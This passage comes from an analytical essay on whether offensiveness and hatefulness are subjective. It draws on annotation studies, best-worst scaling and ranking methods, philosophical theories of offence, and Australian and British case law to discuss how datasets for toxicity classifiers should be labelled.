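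Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with the scores from the earlier study. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, from which they infer that the earlier raters were probably mostly white. They may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence, because a sample that matches the US population has several white raters for every Black or Asian one, and averages of more ratings are less noisy. Suppose each comment had six white raters and one Black rater, and the groups judged in exactly the same way. With an alpha of 0.29 and a correlation of 0.66 for the white average, the expected correlation for the single Black rater would be about 0.42, close to the reported 0.4.

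Kumar and colleagues estimated how a rater's traits and experiences change the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The last column below converts the odds to percentages, assuming the comparison group calls 30% of comments toxic.

| Rater | Odds relative to comparison group | Comments called toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion very important (against not important) | 1.84 | 44% |
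| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 (against 35–44) | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.78 | 25% |

Some of these differences would matter to a moderator, and with so many raters they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they leave most individual answers unexplained. Religion has the largest effect, and it would explain about 2% of the variation in yes-or-no answers in a sample split equally between people who consider it very important and people who don't consider it important. The figures on experience may be less reliable, because people answered those questions after rating the comments, which may have influenced what they remembered or counted as toxic.

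Men and women gave similar ratings in both studies, but the results for age conflict. Young adults were the most likely to call a comment toxic in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, while people over 60 gave the highest ratings in POPQUORN. The studies used different comments and worded the question differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. A group doesn't seem to have a fixed level of sensitivity that researchers could measure once and apply to any dataset.

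### Do beliefs explain more?

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines what annotators believe as well as who they are. In its first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts, which were either anti-Black, written in African American English, or contained swearing that didn't refer to any identity. The three groups didn't overlap, so none of the anti-Black posts contained swearing. The raters then answered questionnaires about their attitudes. The table shows how these attitudes correlate with ratings of offensiveness.

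| Attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the differences between raters on the anti-Black posts, conservative politics for about 14%, gender for about 2.5% and race for about 1%. These shares can't be added together, because the traits overlap. They also aren't comparable with the POPQUORN figures, because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over several posts of the same kind, which removes much of the noise.

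The link with racist beliefs arises partly because the questionnaire and the posts cover similar views. The questionnaire measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities, and one of the posts asks why there is no white history month. Somebody who agrees with a post is unlikely to find it offensive. But Liu's theory would predict this, because a person who doesn't endorse a norm has no reason to be offended when someone violates it.

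In the last three rows of the table, conservative and traditional raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than other raters did, but found the swearing more offensive. Their ratings therefore depended on which norm a post violated, not just on how easily they were offended in general. So averages over a mixed set of comments, as in POPQUORN, can understate how much a rater's background matters, because a group's harsher ratings of one kind of text can cancel out its more lenient ratings of another.

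The first study used only 15 posts, so its results could depend on the particular examples. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with stronger racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, but support for unrestricted speech was no longer significantly linked to offensiveness ratings. Conservative and traditional raters found posts in African American English more offensive. In the first study, no attitude predicted how offensive people found the dialect, possibly because those posts contained less vulgar language. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, White and Black raters didn't differ significantly in their ratings of the dialect in either study.

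Sap and colleagues conclude from these patterns that toxicity is subjective. Their results show that a dataset's labels can depend on the annotators' beliefs. But the variation alone doesn't settle whether there is a shared standard, since people also disagree about questions that have right answers. In a separate POPQUORN task, people answered questions about a short passage, and their accuracy varied with race, age and education, even though the passage's meaning is not a matter of individual reaction.

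Cercas Curry and colleagues make this point themselves about racism and sexism, saying that annotators disagree about these because some lack the experience to recognise them. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, people's racist beliefs predicted their ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were slightly better than their ratings of how offensive the posts were (−0.57 against −0.51). If such variation doesn't make racism subjective, similar variation isn't enough to make offensiveness subjective.

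### Different limits on a shared scale

Most of the variation in ratings remains after accounting for the text and the rater's group, and it isn't clear how much of it reflects lasting differences in taste. Someone who gives a comment a 4 today might give it a 2 next week. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same comments twice. If people mostly repeated their answers, the remaining variation would be personal, but if they didn't, much of it would be noise rather than evidence of individual standards.

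A platform that uses Perspective must choose the score above which a comment counts as toxic. Kumar and colleagues found that setting this threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting it for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average. This suggests that individual differences matter much more than group differences, though with about 20 comments per person, a personal threshold can easily fit chance patterns as well as real preferences.

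But changing the threshold doesn't change the order in which Perspective ranks the comments. Imagine ten comments arranged from mildest to harshest. One reader objects to the last three and another to the last seven. They disagree about whether four of the comments are objectionable, but they agree completely about which comments are worse. If personal thresholds on a common ranking match people's answers much better than a single threshold does, then a good part of the disagreement is about how harsh a comment must be to count as offensive, rather than about which comments are harsher.

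The results by Sap and colleagues show that a single ranking of offensiveness can't capture everyone's judgements. A traditionalist may rank a swear word as more offensive than a politely worded racist remark, while someone else ranks them the other way round, and no threshold will reconcile the two. Asking annotators to rate vulgarity and prejudice separately might remove some of this conflict, because they would no longer have to decide how much each should count towards an overall rating.

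## Can there be an impersonal standard of offensiveness?

Offensiveness may be a property of an act, which people judge by shared norms, much as they judge whether a guest was rude. An annotator can make that kind of judgement without feeling anything, and can get it wrong. Taking offence is different because it happens in someone's mind, so variation in people's feelings doesn't settle whether a text is offensive.

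A slur can be offensive even if nobody who heard it minded. A reply on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, compares this to throwing a punch that misses, since the person who threw it deserves no credit for the miss. *Offensive Conduct*, a 1990 Rutgers dissertation, defines offensive conduct as treating others without due consideration or respect, and rejects the usual definition of it as conduct that causes distress. Under the dissertation's definition, an annotator has to judge how the writer treats someone, and the annotator's own distress is at most a clue.

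An impersonal standard of offensiveness would not have to be universal. It could differ between countries and change over time, as long as two people who applied it correctly to the same text in the same setting would reach the same answer.

### Feinberg and the forecast of reactions

Joel Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985) is about when the state may ban conduct because it offends people. Feinberg starts from feelings rather than norms. In an earlier volume, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), he defines offence as a miscellany of mental states, including disgust, irritation, embarrassment and even boredom. These states have little in common except that they don't hurt but everyone dislikes them.

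Even so, Feinberg's theory includes factors that an outsider can judge. Simester and von Hirsch (2002) summarise his test in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*. A legislator first considers how many people the conduct offends, how intensely, and how easily they could avoid it. The legislator then weighs this against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, whether that person could do it elsewhere with less offence, and its value to society. Free expression of opinion always counts as valuable. Pornography is a less serious offence in an adult cinema than in a public place, because people can avoid it by not going to the cinema.

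To apply the first part of this test, a stranger judging a comment has to predict how many readers would mind it, how much, and whether they could easily avoid it. The stranger's own disgust counts only as one reader's. The prediction is impersonal because a survey could prove it wrong, and it doesn't require deciding which reactions are justified. Feinberg thinks people's reasons for taking offence are irrelevant, partly because they find it hard to explain what disgusts them. If nearly everyone predictably takes intense offence at conduct of little value, he considers a ban reasonable "even when the protected sensibilities are not".

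Simester and von Hirsch object that Feinberg's test is too broad. If enough people found begging sufficiently irritating, the test could justify banning it, even though beggars may have no other way to live. They argue that a complainant needs a reason beyond disliking the conduct or feeling insulted by it. Someone who says that a stranger's bright orange tie gets on their nerves hasn't shown that the wearer did anything wrong. Wearing it to an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball is different, because there the colour can be an insult. Social convention gives words and gestures their insulting meaning, but Simester and von Hirsch ground the wrong in people's dignity, which gives them a claim against intentionally demeaning treatment.

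On this view, an annotator would have to say what is wrong with the text, for example that it compares immigrants to vermin. This suits annotation better than forecasting how a large audience would feel, which few annotators know, because a second annotator can check the stated reason against the text. But Simester and von Hirsch are writing about criminal law, where punishment implies blame. A platform that only hides a comment behind a warning doesn't need to show that the commenter did wrong, so a forecast may be enough.

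Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, argues that regulating offence can make people more likely to take offence. A standard based on predicted reactions could therefore also become stricter simply because people apply it.

### McTernan and social standing

Emily McTernan's *On Taking Offence* (2023) treats offence as a single, distinct emotion. Bennett (2024), in *Should I get angry*, quotes the book's definition: a person who takes offence perceives an act as an affront to their social standing, feels estranged, even if only briefly, from whoever did it, and tends to withdraw from them. Social standing means, roughly, how people expect others to treat them. The withdrawal can be as small as not laughing at a joke.

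This is awkward for annotation because it implies that strangers often should not take offence. McTernan argues that people who take offence at a slight to an unrelated person or group are mistaken about the object of their offence. In *Taking Offence*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, she compares them to someone who feels proud of a beautiful fish in the sea, an example from David Hume. She thinks outsiders should feel indignation instead. If she is right, it is often a mistake to ask crowd workers whether a comment about another person or group offends them, but they could still judge whether it is an affront to that person's or group's standing.

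Liu holds that people can take offence for others because they see one of their own norms under attack. McTernan's view seems to conflict with this, but McTernan allows that some remarks also break general norms about "what we don't say around here", which can affront everyone who upholds those norms. It may therefore be appropriate for an annotator who shares them to take offence at a remark about strangers.

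The definition refers to a person's standing as that person perceives it, so people with an inflated idea of their standing may take offence at being treated as equals. McTernan accepts that this happens, and defends taking offence mainly when it resists unequal treatment. This suggests that the stranger could judge whether the text treats its target as less than an equal. That standard doesn't depend on the stranger's feelings, but it is a moral one and doesn't just describe existing norms.

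The norms may also be in dispute. McTernan describes taking offence as a way of negotiating them, and says that some people now take offence when someone breaks the old norms, and others when someone follows them. An annotator who has to apply "the" norm must then pick a side. Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended* (2024) quotes McTernan as saying that very powerful people can easily signal offence and get others to accept it. The norms that annotators have learned may therefore reflect some people's complaints more than others'. McTernan also worries about platforms deleting "offensive" posts before anyone sees them, because users then can't contest the norm, though she accepts some regulation of grossly offensive material.

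Bennett objects that McTernan doesn't adequately distinguish offence from anger. An aggressive man in a pub who thinks a stranger is staring at him takes offence but confronts the stranger instead of withdrawing. If the two emotions are this hard to separate, annotators who report being "offended" may be reporting different emotions.

Bennett's alternative supports an impersonal standard more directly. He argues that a situation can merit an emotion, as truth merits belief. Withdrawing from someone can be fitting because they have violated the basic terms of a shared community. One could then define an act as offensive if it merits offence. Someone who isn't offended could still judge that the act merits offence, just as Bennett thinks people who aren't religious can understand why kneeling expresses reverence.

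### Section 18C and the reasonable member of a group

Judges often have to decide whether words aimed at other people are offensive, and unlike most annotators, they have to give reasons. Section 18C of Australia's *Racial Discrimination Act 1975* makes it unlawful to do an act "otherwise than in private" if the act is "reasonably likely" to "offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate" a person or group and is done because of race, colour or national or ethnic origin. A Parliament of Australia committee report describes this as a civil wrong, so it isn't a crime.

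Because of the words "reasonably likely", a court doesn't have to rely on how anyone actually reacted. In a Federal Court of Australia (2011) case about newspaper articles and blog posts, Justice Bromberg assessed the likely reaction of an ordinary or reasonable member of the group concerned, with the characteristics one would expect of a member of a free and tolerant society, so an unusually sensitive member doesn't set the standard. The chance of offence must also be real, not fanciful.

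A complainant's sincere reaction isn't enough to win under this test. In *Prior v Queensland University of Technology & Ors* (2016), the Federal Circuit Court dismissed a complaint without a full trial because it found the words weren't reasonably likely to offend. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia (2026) considered a tweet in which the politician Pauline Hanson told another politician, Mehreen Faruqi, to "piss off back to Pakistan". They agreed with the trial judge that the tweet was reasonably likely to offend a reasonable person in Faruqi's position and reasonable members of the groups the judge had identified.

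Critics object to the section's low threshold and to whose standpoint it uses. A Curtin University (2016) presentation lists the low threshold first among the criticisms and quotes the lawyer James Spigelman, who says that protecting feelings against offence isn't a proper aim of the law. It also lists the "reasonable victim" test and the lack of any requirement that someone was actually offended. Senator Fierravanti-Wells proposed judging by the standards of a generic reasonable person, "the person on the Bondi tram". The Executive Council of Australian Jewry's *18C 10 Key Points to Guide the Perplexed* (2017) replies that such a person can't fairly assess what is likely to offend the targeted group. *Protecting people from racism and ensuring freedom of speech* (2014), by the advocacy group PIAC, takes a position between the two, recommending that a community standards test be required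 to consider the impact on the relevant racial group.

The Executive Council has a good point, because outsiders may not know the history of a word or stereotype. But this is a reason to inform the judge rather than give up on an impersonal test. The reasonable group member is imaginary too, and the 2026 court approved the trial judge's use of evidence relevant to the question. Disagreement within a group is a harder problem. In Chance and Chang's study, for example, the annotators agreed no better than chance on which uses of the n-word were reclaimed. When a judge decides which of a group's common views is the reasonable one, the judge's own values can easily influence the choice.

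### Collins and the standards of society

British law takes the standpoint of society more broadly. The Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public electronic network. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Collins* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of a man who had used racist slurs in phone calls and recorded messages to his member of parliament's offices. One member of staff who listened to the messages was upset, another wasn't, and a third found them depressing. The member of parliament took no personal offence but worried about the staff.

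Lord Bingham held that none of these reactions could decide the case. The crime is complete when someone sends the message, even if nobody ever hears it. Guilt can't depend on whether the person who receives it happens to be deeply offended. Courts must instead apply "the standards of an open and just multi-racial society" to the words in their context. He described these standards as reasonably enlightened but not perfectionist, and noted that people sometimes use insulting words affectionately or proudly.

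It isn't entirely clear whose standpoint this is. Lord Carswell's test was what "reasonable persons in our society" would find grossly offensive. But Lord Bingham also asked whether the message was liable to cause gross offence "to those to whom it relates", which points to the minorities the caller insulted. Lord Carswell noted that the magistrates had expressed no view on how a reasonable member of those minorities would react. The two standpoints are compatible if a reasonable member of a multiracial society takes into account what slurs mean to their targets, in which case a slur wouldn't become acceptable just because the majority didn't mind it.

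The main criticism is that courts applying this standard reached different results. The magistrates had found the messages offensive but not grossly offensive. Two High Court judges ruled that they were entitled to do so, but the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. *Public privacy* (2006), a post on a criminal law blog, calls this embarrassing because the question was essentially one of fact. SCL's *Offensive Electronic Messages* says the disagreement was about the standards of the "reasonable person". If judges can't agree on what such a person would think, crowd workers might not be able to either.

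However, all three courts accepted that the messages were offensive and disagreed only about whether they were "grossly" so. Lord Carswell also suspected that the magistrates had given some weight to how the actual listeners reacted, in which case they hadn't applied quite the same test. One case can't show how often judges agree, especially since appeals tend to involve disputed cases.

Annotators also usually know less about the context than a court does. In the High Court, Lord Justice Sedley pointed out that a scriptwriter who emails menacing or offensive dialogue to a director offends nobody. An annotator who sees only the dialogue could apply the right standard and still wrongly label it offensive.

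### Comparing comments with best-worst scaling

If people disagree mainly about how offensive a comment must be to be labeled offensive, researchers can try asking them to compare comments instead. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) did this in *Ruddit* for 6,000 Reddit comments, using best-worst scaling. An annotator sees four comments and picks the most and least offensive. These two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most offensive and D the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown.

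Hada and colleagues created 12,000 sets of four, with each comment appearing in eight sets. Six people judged each set, which gave 48 judgements per comment. The score is:

score = (times chosen as most offensive − times chosen as least offensive) / number of judgements

A comment that annotators chose as most offensive 30 times and as least offensive 6 times would score (30 − 6) / 48 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1. A comment scores 0 if annotators never choose it or if they choose it equally often as most and least offensive, so the score can't distinguish a bland comment from a divisive one.

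The method removes the effect of personal thresholds, because annotators judge only which comments are harsher, not how harsh a comment must be to count as offensive. It also helps with desensitisation, because annotators who have just read several vile comments may stop calling milder ones offensive but can still tell which of two is worse.

Standard agreement measures don't suit this method, because disagreement about two similar comments is useful information that gives them similar scores. Hada and colleagues therefore measured split-half reliability. They randomly divided the answers for each set into two halves, scored the comments separately from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Over 100 repetitions, the correlation averaged 0.88 for the scores and 0.86 for the rankings. The full scores use twice as many answers as each half, so their reliability should be higher,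 at about 2 × 0.88 / (1 + 0.88) = 0.94.

This is good evidence that a crowd can produce a stable ranking of comments by offensiveness, but not that any two people would agree closely. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.88 from 24 judgements implies a correlation of only about 0.23 between single judgements. Each best-worst answer gives very little information about any one comment, so much of the reliability comes from averaging, as it did in POPQUORN.

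The 0.88 is probably also somewhat inflated. The scale runs from supportive to offensive, so some choices are as easy as telling thanks from abuse. Both halves used the same sets of four comments, so a comment that happened to appear among mild ones would look harsh in both. Hada and colleagues also labelled about 5% of the data themselves and discarded all annotations from anyone who scored below 70% accuracy on it. This removes careless annotators, but it could also remove people who sincerely rank comments differently.

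A tougher test is whether different people using a different method rank comments in the same order, and they largely did. Scores from the earlier Ruddit study had a correlation of 0.67 with the average POPQUORN ratings. If both methods measured exactly the same thing, the expected correlation would be about 0.86, given how reliable each is. The difference doesn't show that the two groups had different standards, because the many borderline comments in POPQUORN lower the correlation.

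Swear words alone don't explain the order either. Some comments with phrases like "hell yes" got low scores, while a remark that someone looked like "a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection" scored on the offensive side without any swearing. The instructions defined offensive language broadly, including hurtful sarcasm and harm to a person's self-concept. Annotators produced a shared order even though the instructions encouraged them to follow their instincts.

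### Ranking dictionary definitions

Nguyen, McGillivray and Yasseri (2017) compared ranking texts with judging them one at a time in *Emo, Love, and God*, a study of Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define slang. They first ran pilots in which workers judged how offensive individual definitions were, and in what way, but this caused confusion and disagreement. Some workers may not have known whether to judge the word or its definition, since a definition can explain an offensive word politely or an ordinary word offensively. People also had different thresholds for offensiveness, which made it hard to ask for a yes-or-no answer.

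The researchers then asked workers to rank three definitions of the same word. They report higher agreement but give no figure for the pilots, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Some of the improvement may have come from comparing definitions of a single word, which would reduce confusion between the word and its definition.

Kendall's W measures agreement in the final task. It is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings cancel out completely. The results for "dad" show how it works, where 3 is the most offensive.

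| Definition of "dad" | Five workers' ranks | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fatherly best friend | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| The man who got your mother pregnant | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 11 |
| A defence of fathers, with swearing and criticism of mothers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 14 |

If the workers had no shared order, each sum would be close to 10. The squared differences between the actual sums and 10 are 25, 1 and 16, which add up to 42. If all five workers agreed, the sums would be 5, 10 and 15, and the squared differences would add up to 50. W is therefore 42 / 50, or 0.84.

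The average W over 1,322 words was 0.51. Five workers ranking at random would average about 0.2, so 0.51 indicates only moderate agreement, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.39 between two workers' rankings. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded words whose definitions at least one worker had called equally offensive or inoffensive, W rose to 0.71, or a correlation of about 0.64. This suggests that people agree fairly well on the order when they all see a difference, but the exclusion also removed many of the hardest comparisons.

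For 326 of the words, most workers said none of the definitions was offensive. A ranking always puts one definition at the top, even if all of them are harmless, so by itself it can't show where offensiveness begins.

### A shared order and a disputed line

Ruddit, the Urban Dictionary study and *Collins* all suggest that people can roughly agree on what is more offensive while disagreeing about the threshold. A platform could therefore set a practical impersonal standard by choosing a score or publishing examples of comments just above and below its limit. Moderators could then compare new comments with those examples instead of applying their own thresholds.

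The data don't determine where that limit should be, because it depends on what the platform does with the result. It makes sense to hide a comment behind a warning at a lower level of offensiveness than a court would require to punish its writer. In *Collins*, Lord Justice Sedley explained the word "grossly" this way, saying that Parliament had wanted to interfere as little as possible with free expression. Two people who set different limits may therefore agree on how offensive a comment is but disagree about what should happen to it.

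The claim that everyone shares the order is the weaker part of the argument. Agreement between random halves of the annotators doesn't establish it, because both halves contain roughly the same mix of people. If 70% of annotators ranked swearing as worse than polite racism and 30% ranked them the other way round, both halves would show about the same split, and the scores would look very reliable despite the minority's disagreement. A better test would divide annotators by background or attitude and compare the groups' rankings, but Hada and colleagues know nothing about their annotators except that they live in the United States.

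Even a ranking that all groups shared could be mistaken. *Offensive Conduct* criticises the majoritarian approach of ranking the seriousness of offensive conduct empirically, and Hada and colleagues say that their scores aren't the "correct" values. If most people underestimate how demeaning a remark is, asking more people will make its score more precise but no more accurate. To correct the score, someone would have to give the kind of reason that Simester and von Hirsch require, such as that the remark treats its target as an inferior.

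## Is hatefulness less subjective than offensiveness?

Treating people as inferior because of their race or sex is racist or sexist as well as offensive. Cercas Curry and colleagues group racism and sexism under "isms", a term for prejudice, stereotyping and discrimination based on a personal characteristic. They regard offence as an individual reaction, but they think an annotator who fails to see that a text is racist has made a mistake. Isms draw on stereotypes shared across a culture, so there is a right answer to whether a text expresses one, though it depends on when and where the text was written.

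Many researchers who work with annotators disagree that hatefulness is less subjective than offensiveness. For example, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Just Who or What* that whether a word is hateful in context is inherently subjective.

### Stereotypes as facts about a culture

A stereotype has to be shared by a group, so a belief that only one person holds is not a stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite research by Haslam and colleagues, who argue that stereotypes arise when people act as members of a group and press one another to agree. Researchers have also catalogued the gender stereotypes of particular cultures, which would be hard to do if these existed only in individual minds. People who reject a stereotype usually still know it, so an annotator can recognise one without believing it or being upset by it.

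This is why Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguish relativism from subjectivism, which allows no shared truths. If a matter is relative, a culture or society sets the standard, and its members can get it wrong. They suggest that humour may be subjective and that beauty is culturally defined. Hand gestures are perhaps a clearer example of something relative. Different gestures are rude in different countries, but a visitor can be mistaken about the local rule.

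They also separate whether a text is hateful from whether a forum should allow it. An academic article on swearing may contain gendered slurs that would be out of place in a public debate. A reader's view of where a text belongs therefore doesn't change whether it is hateful.

Relativism creates a problem for Cercas Curry and colleagues' position. If a culture sets the standard, a prejudice that everyone in the culture accepts might seem not to count as an ism there. They clearly don't want that result, because they say some isms are still socially acceptable. The culture can determine which stereotypes exist, but something else has to explain why expressing them is hateful. They mention the harm that isms do to their targets, which is a good candidate, but people can disagree about harm too.

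### Why annotators might miss an ism

Two kinds of ism are easy to miss because they don't sound hostile. A benevolent ism looks like praise, such as Cercas Curry and colleagues' example that Asians are high achievers. This stereotype leads others to resent Asians for achieving too much and to assume that they lack social skills, and it can hurt Asians who feel they don't live up to it. A scientific ism presents a stereotype as biology, such as the claim that women are naturally more nurturing than men because of the roles their distant ancestors had. Studies of hunter-gatherer societies suggest that this account of ancestral roles may be wrong.

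The scientific ism is harder to annotate than Cercas Curry and colleagues acknowledge. Some biological generalisations about groups are true and harmless, such as the statement that men are taller than women on average. To tell these from isms, an annotator has to know some science or judge what the writer is using the claim for. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about the science or the writer's purpose.

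Other annotators may recognise an ism but not say so. Open prejudice has become less acceptable in many countries, so people don't want to label a statement homophobic if they agree with it, since that would imply they are homophobic too. Some may also ignore an ism for political reasons.

The most important explanation Cercas Curry and colleagues offer is annotators' competence. They draw on standpoint theory, which they associate with the philosopher Sandra Harding. They take it to mean that annotators, whatever their training, are largely competent only within their own lived experience. Their main evidence is a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues, which they summarize as finding that white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They recommend recruiting annotators with relevant experience and letting others indicate when they lack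 it.

Black annotators may well notice veiled racism that white annotators miss. But a researcher can't show that one group is less competent without knowing the right answers. The two groups' ratings alone can show only that the groups differ. The reason for believing one group over the other has to come from standpoint theory, and someone who doubts the theory will see two perspectives in the same data. Researchers can't even check for a difference in 78 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, because those datasets don't report who the annotators were.

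### Does knowledge explain the difference?

A better test of competence measures people's knowledge separately from their judgements about racism. *The Marley Hypothesis* describes a study of this kind with white students at a university in the American Midwest and Black students at two historically Black universities. The students took a history test in which they had to tell real events from invented ones, so they couldn't do well just by believing every report of racism. The white students did worse on the test and perceived less racism, both in single incidents and in society at large. The gap in knowledge statistically accounted for at least part of the gap in perception.

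The result has not replicated well. In *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (2018), Strickhouser and colleagues repeated the study twice in another part of the country. The difference in knowledge between white and Black participants was much smaller than in the original study and not statistically significant, so it couldn't explain a difference in perception.

One experiment gives the competence account some support. Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring History, Denying Racism*, taught some white participants about the history of racism in US housing policy, and they then acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. The lesson may have given them knowledge they lacked, but it may also have changed their values or let them guess what answer the researchers wanted. All these studies are about how people perceive racism in general, and annotators who label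 tweets may need a different kind of knowledge, such as which phrases are coded insults.

### Differing perspectives as data

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that people hold "diverse valid beliefs" about what is hateful. Some of these beliefs are more widely accepted than others, but there is "no single objective truth". A researcher can survey the beliefs, or choose one and tell annotators to apply it, but the choice will reflect the dataset's purpose. A social media company, for example, needs labels that follow its own policy.

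Cercas Curry and colleagues object that this treats abuse as individually subjective and disregards social norms. The criticism seems only partly fair. Röttger and colleagues speak of beliefs, which people can share and argue about. They also accept having annotators apply a common written standard, but deny that any one standard is the correct one.

Other researchers go further and want to keep annotators' different views in the data. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels for each text and then reduce them to one. In the strong form, they keep all the labels when they train or test a classifier. The simplest way to do this is to repeat each text in the training data once for every label an annotator gave it.

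Basile and colleagues place judgements on a spectrum instead of strictly dividing questions into subjective and objective. Nobody's judgement is completely subjective, because everyone grows up in a culture and shares a language with others, and no judgement is completely objective, because everyone judges from some situation. Hatefulness could therefore be closer to the objective end than offensiveness is, without being a plain fact like the length of a tweet.

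Basile and colleagues also point out that doctors often disagree, and they take this as a reason to keep multiple labels in medicine as well. In one study, agreement between pathologists grading slides of ovarian cancer had a kappa of only 0.25. But the example also supports Cercas Curry and colleagues, since few people would conclude from it that the severity of a cancer depends on who grades it.

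Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) applied perspectivism in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*. They automatically divided annotators into groups, aiming to put people with similar backgrounds together, and created a separate gold standard for each group. On three Twitter datasets in English and Italian, classifiers trained on one group's labels did better than classifiers trained on everyone's labels combined. Combining the group classifiers improved the results again, especially recall. The method can preserve a minority view that a majority vote would erase. In *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021), the same researchers set out to identify the opinions of hate speech victims in particular.

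This shows that disagreement between annotators isn't just random, but it doesn't show that every perspective is valid. A classifier could also learn to predict the labels of a group that consistently fails to notice antisemitism, so systematic error and a real difference in values can look the same in the labels.

Researchers who call abuse subjective don't always treat it that way. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) say that annotators disagree partly because abuse is "inherently ambiguous and subjective". Yet two trained annotators labelled each of the about 25,000 Reddit entries in their dataset, then discussed every disagreement with an expert until they reached a consensus. Some of the disagreements had a clear solution. For example, the phrase "orange man bad" looks like an attack on Donald Trump, but people use it to mock Trump's critics. An annotator who doesn't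 know this is missing a fact about the language rather than seeing it from a different perspective.

### Definitions as ideal types

Wang and colleagues approach the dispute through the definitions of hate speech, using the sociologist Max Weber's notion of an ideal type. An ideal type is a simplified picture that helps a scholar understand something messy, such as capitalism. The scholar builds it by emphasising the features that seem important and leaving others out, not by averaging real cases. The choice of features depends on the scholar's frame of reference, which includes laws, values and cultural norms.

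Wang and colleagues say that a definition of hate speech works the same way. The definitions in the 135 datasets emphasise different things, with 60% naming a basis for the hate, such as the target's identity, and only 36% mentioning intent. A definition based on slurs leaves out antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often rely on coded claims about who controls the world. Frames of reference also change. Meta and X have revised their policies on transphobic hate speech, so guidelines based on such a policy could go out of date.

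Weber also distinguished four motives for action, which Wang and colleagues apply to the speakers. A politician may use hate as a calculated way to win votes, while other people express a sincere belief, lose their temper or repeat the casual misogyny they grew up with. Wang and colleagues say an observer's judgment of hate based on belief depends heavily on whether the observer shares that belief. They conclude that there could be as many ideal types as datasets, each valid in its own context, and that researchers should state their values and assumptions instead of looking for a complete definition.

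This is good advice, but it doesn't establish that hatefulness is subjective. Definitions written for different purposes can leave out different things, and each can still misclassify a text. Wang and colleagues also say that earlier definitions "overlooked" coded antisemitism, a criticism that makes sense only if such texts are hateful whether or not a particular definition covers them. Their argument is stronger against the idea that a single definition could suit every purpose, but Cercas Curry and colleagues don't claim that. They say that a complete and unambiguous scheme may be impossible.

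### Whose norms count?

The harder problem for Cercas Curry and colleagues is that people within one culture disagree about its norms. Vidgen and colleagues use the sentence "I dont think black people face any discrimination" to illustrate animosity, their category for subtle abuse of an identity group. Many Americans probably think something similar. PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (2022) cites a 2020 poll in which 74% of Joe Biden's supporters, but only 9% of Donald Trump's, said that it was a lot more difficult to be Black than white. The poll asked a different question, and people can deny a large gap without denying all discrimination. Still, Americans seem too divided about discrimination for shared cultural norms to determine whether the sentence is abusive.

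Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that norms are fuzzy at the edges and that communities have to keep negotiating them. They add that researchers who create datasets often work at these edges and help determine what is acceptable by drawing a line there. This concedes a lot, because it means that cultural norms are clearest for the texts that need the least discussion, and that a dataset partly creates the norm it is supposed to record for borderline texts.

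Many cases are clear, however. Röttger and colleagues cite a survey by Jiang and colleagues in eight countries. Views on the harmfulness of sexually explicit language varied strongly between the countries, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. Some norms are shared even more widely than Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument requires.

For disputed texts, one could defer to the people they target. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a model that predicts which group a text targets and how individual annotators would rate it, then estimates what members of that group would think. It was 22% better than a baseline at predicting individual ratings. Cercas Curry and colleagues mention this work as an example of taking a knowledgeable minority seriously. But Fleisig and colleagues define the problem as finding out whether a statement offends the group it targets,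 which makes hate depend on offence again, though the group's rather than an individual's. If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, the group members' judgements matter because they recognise the stereotype, whether or not it offends them.

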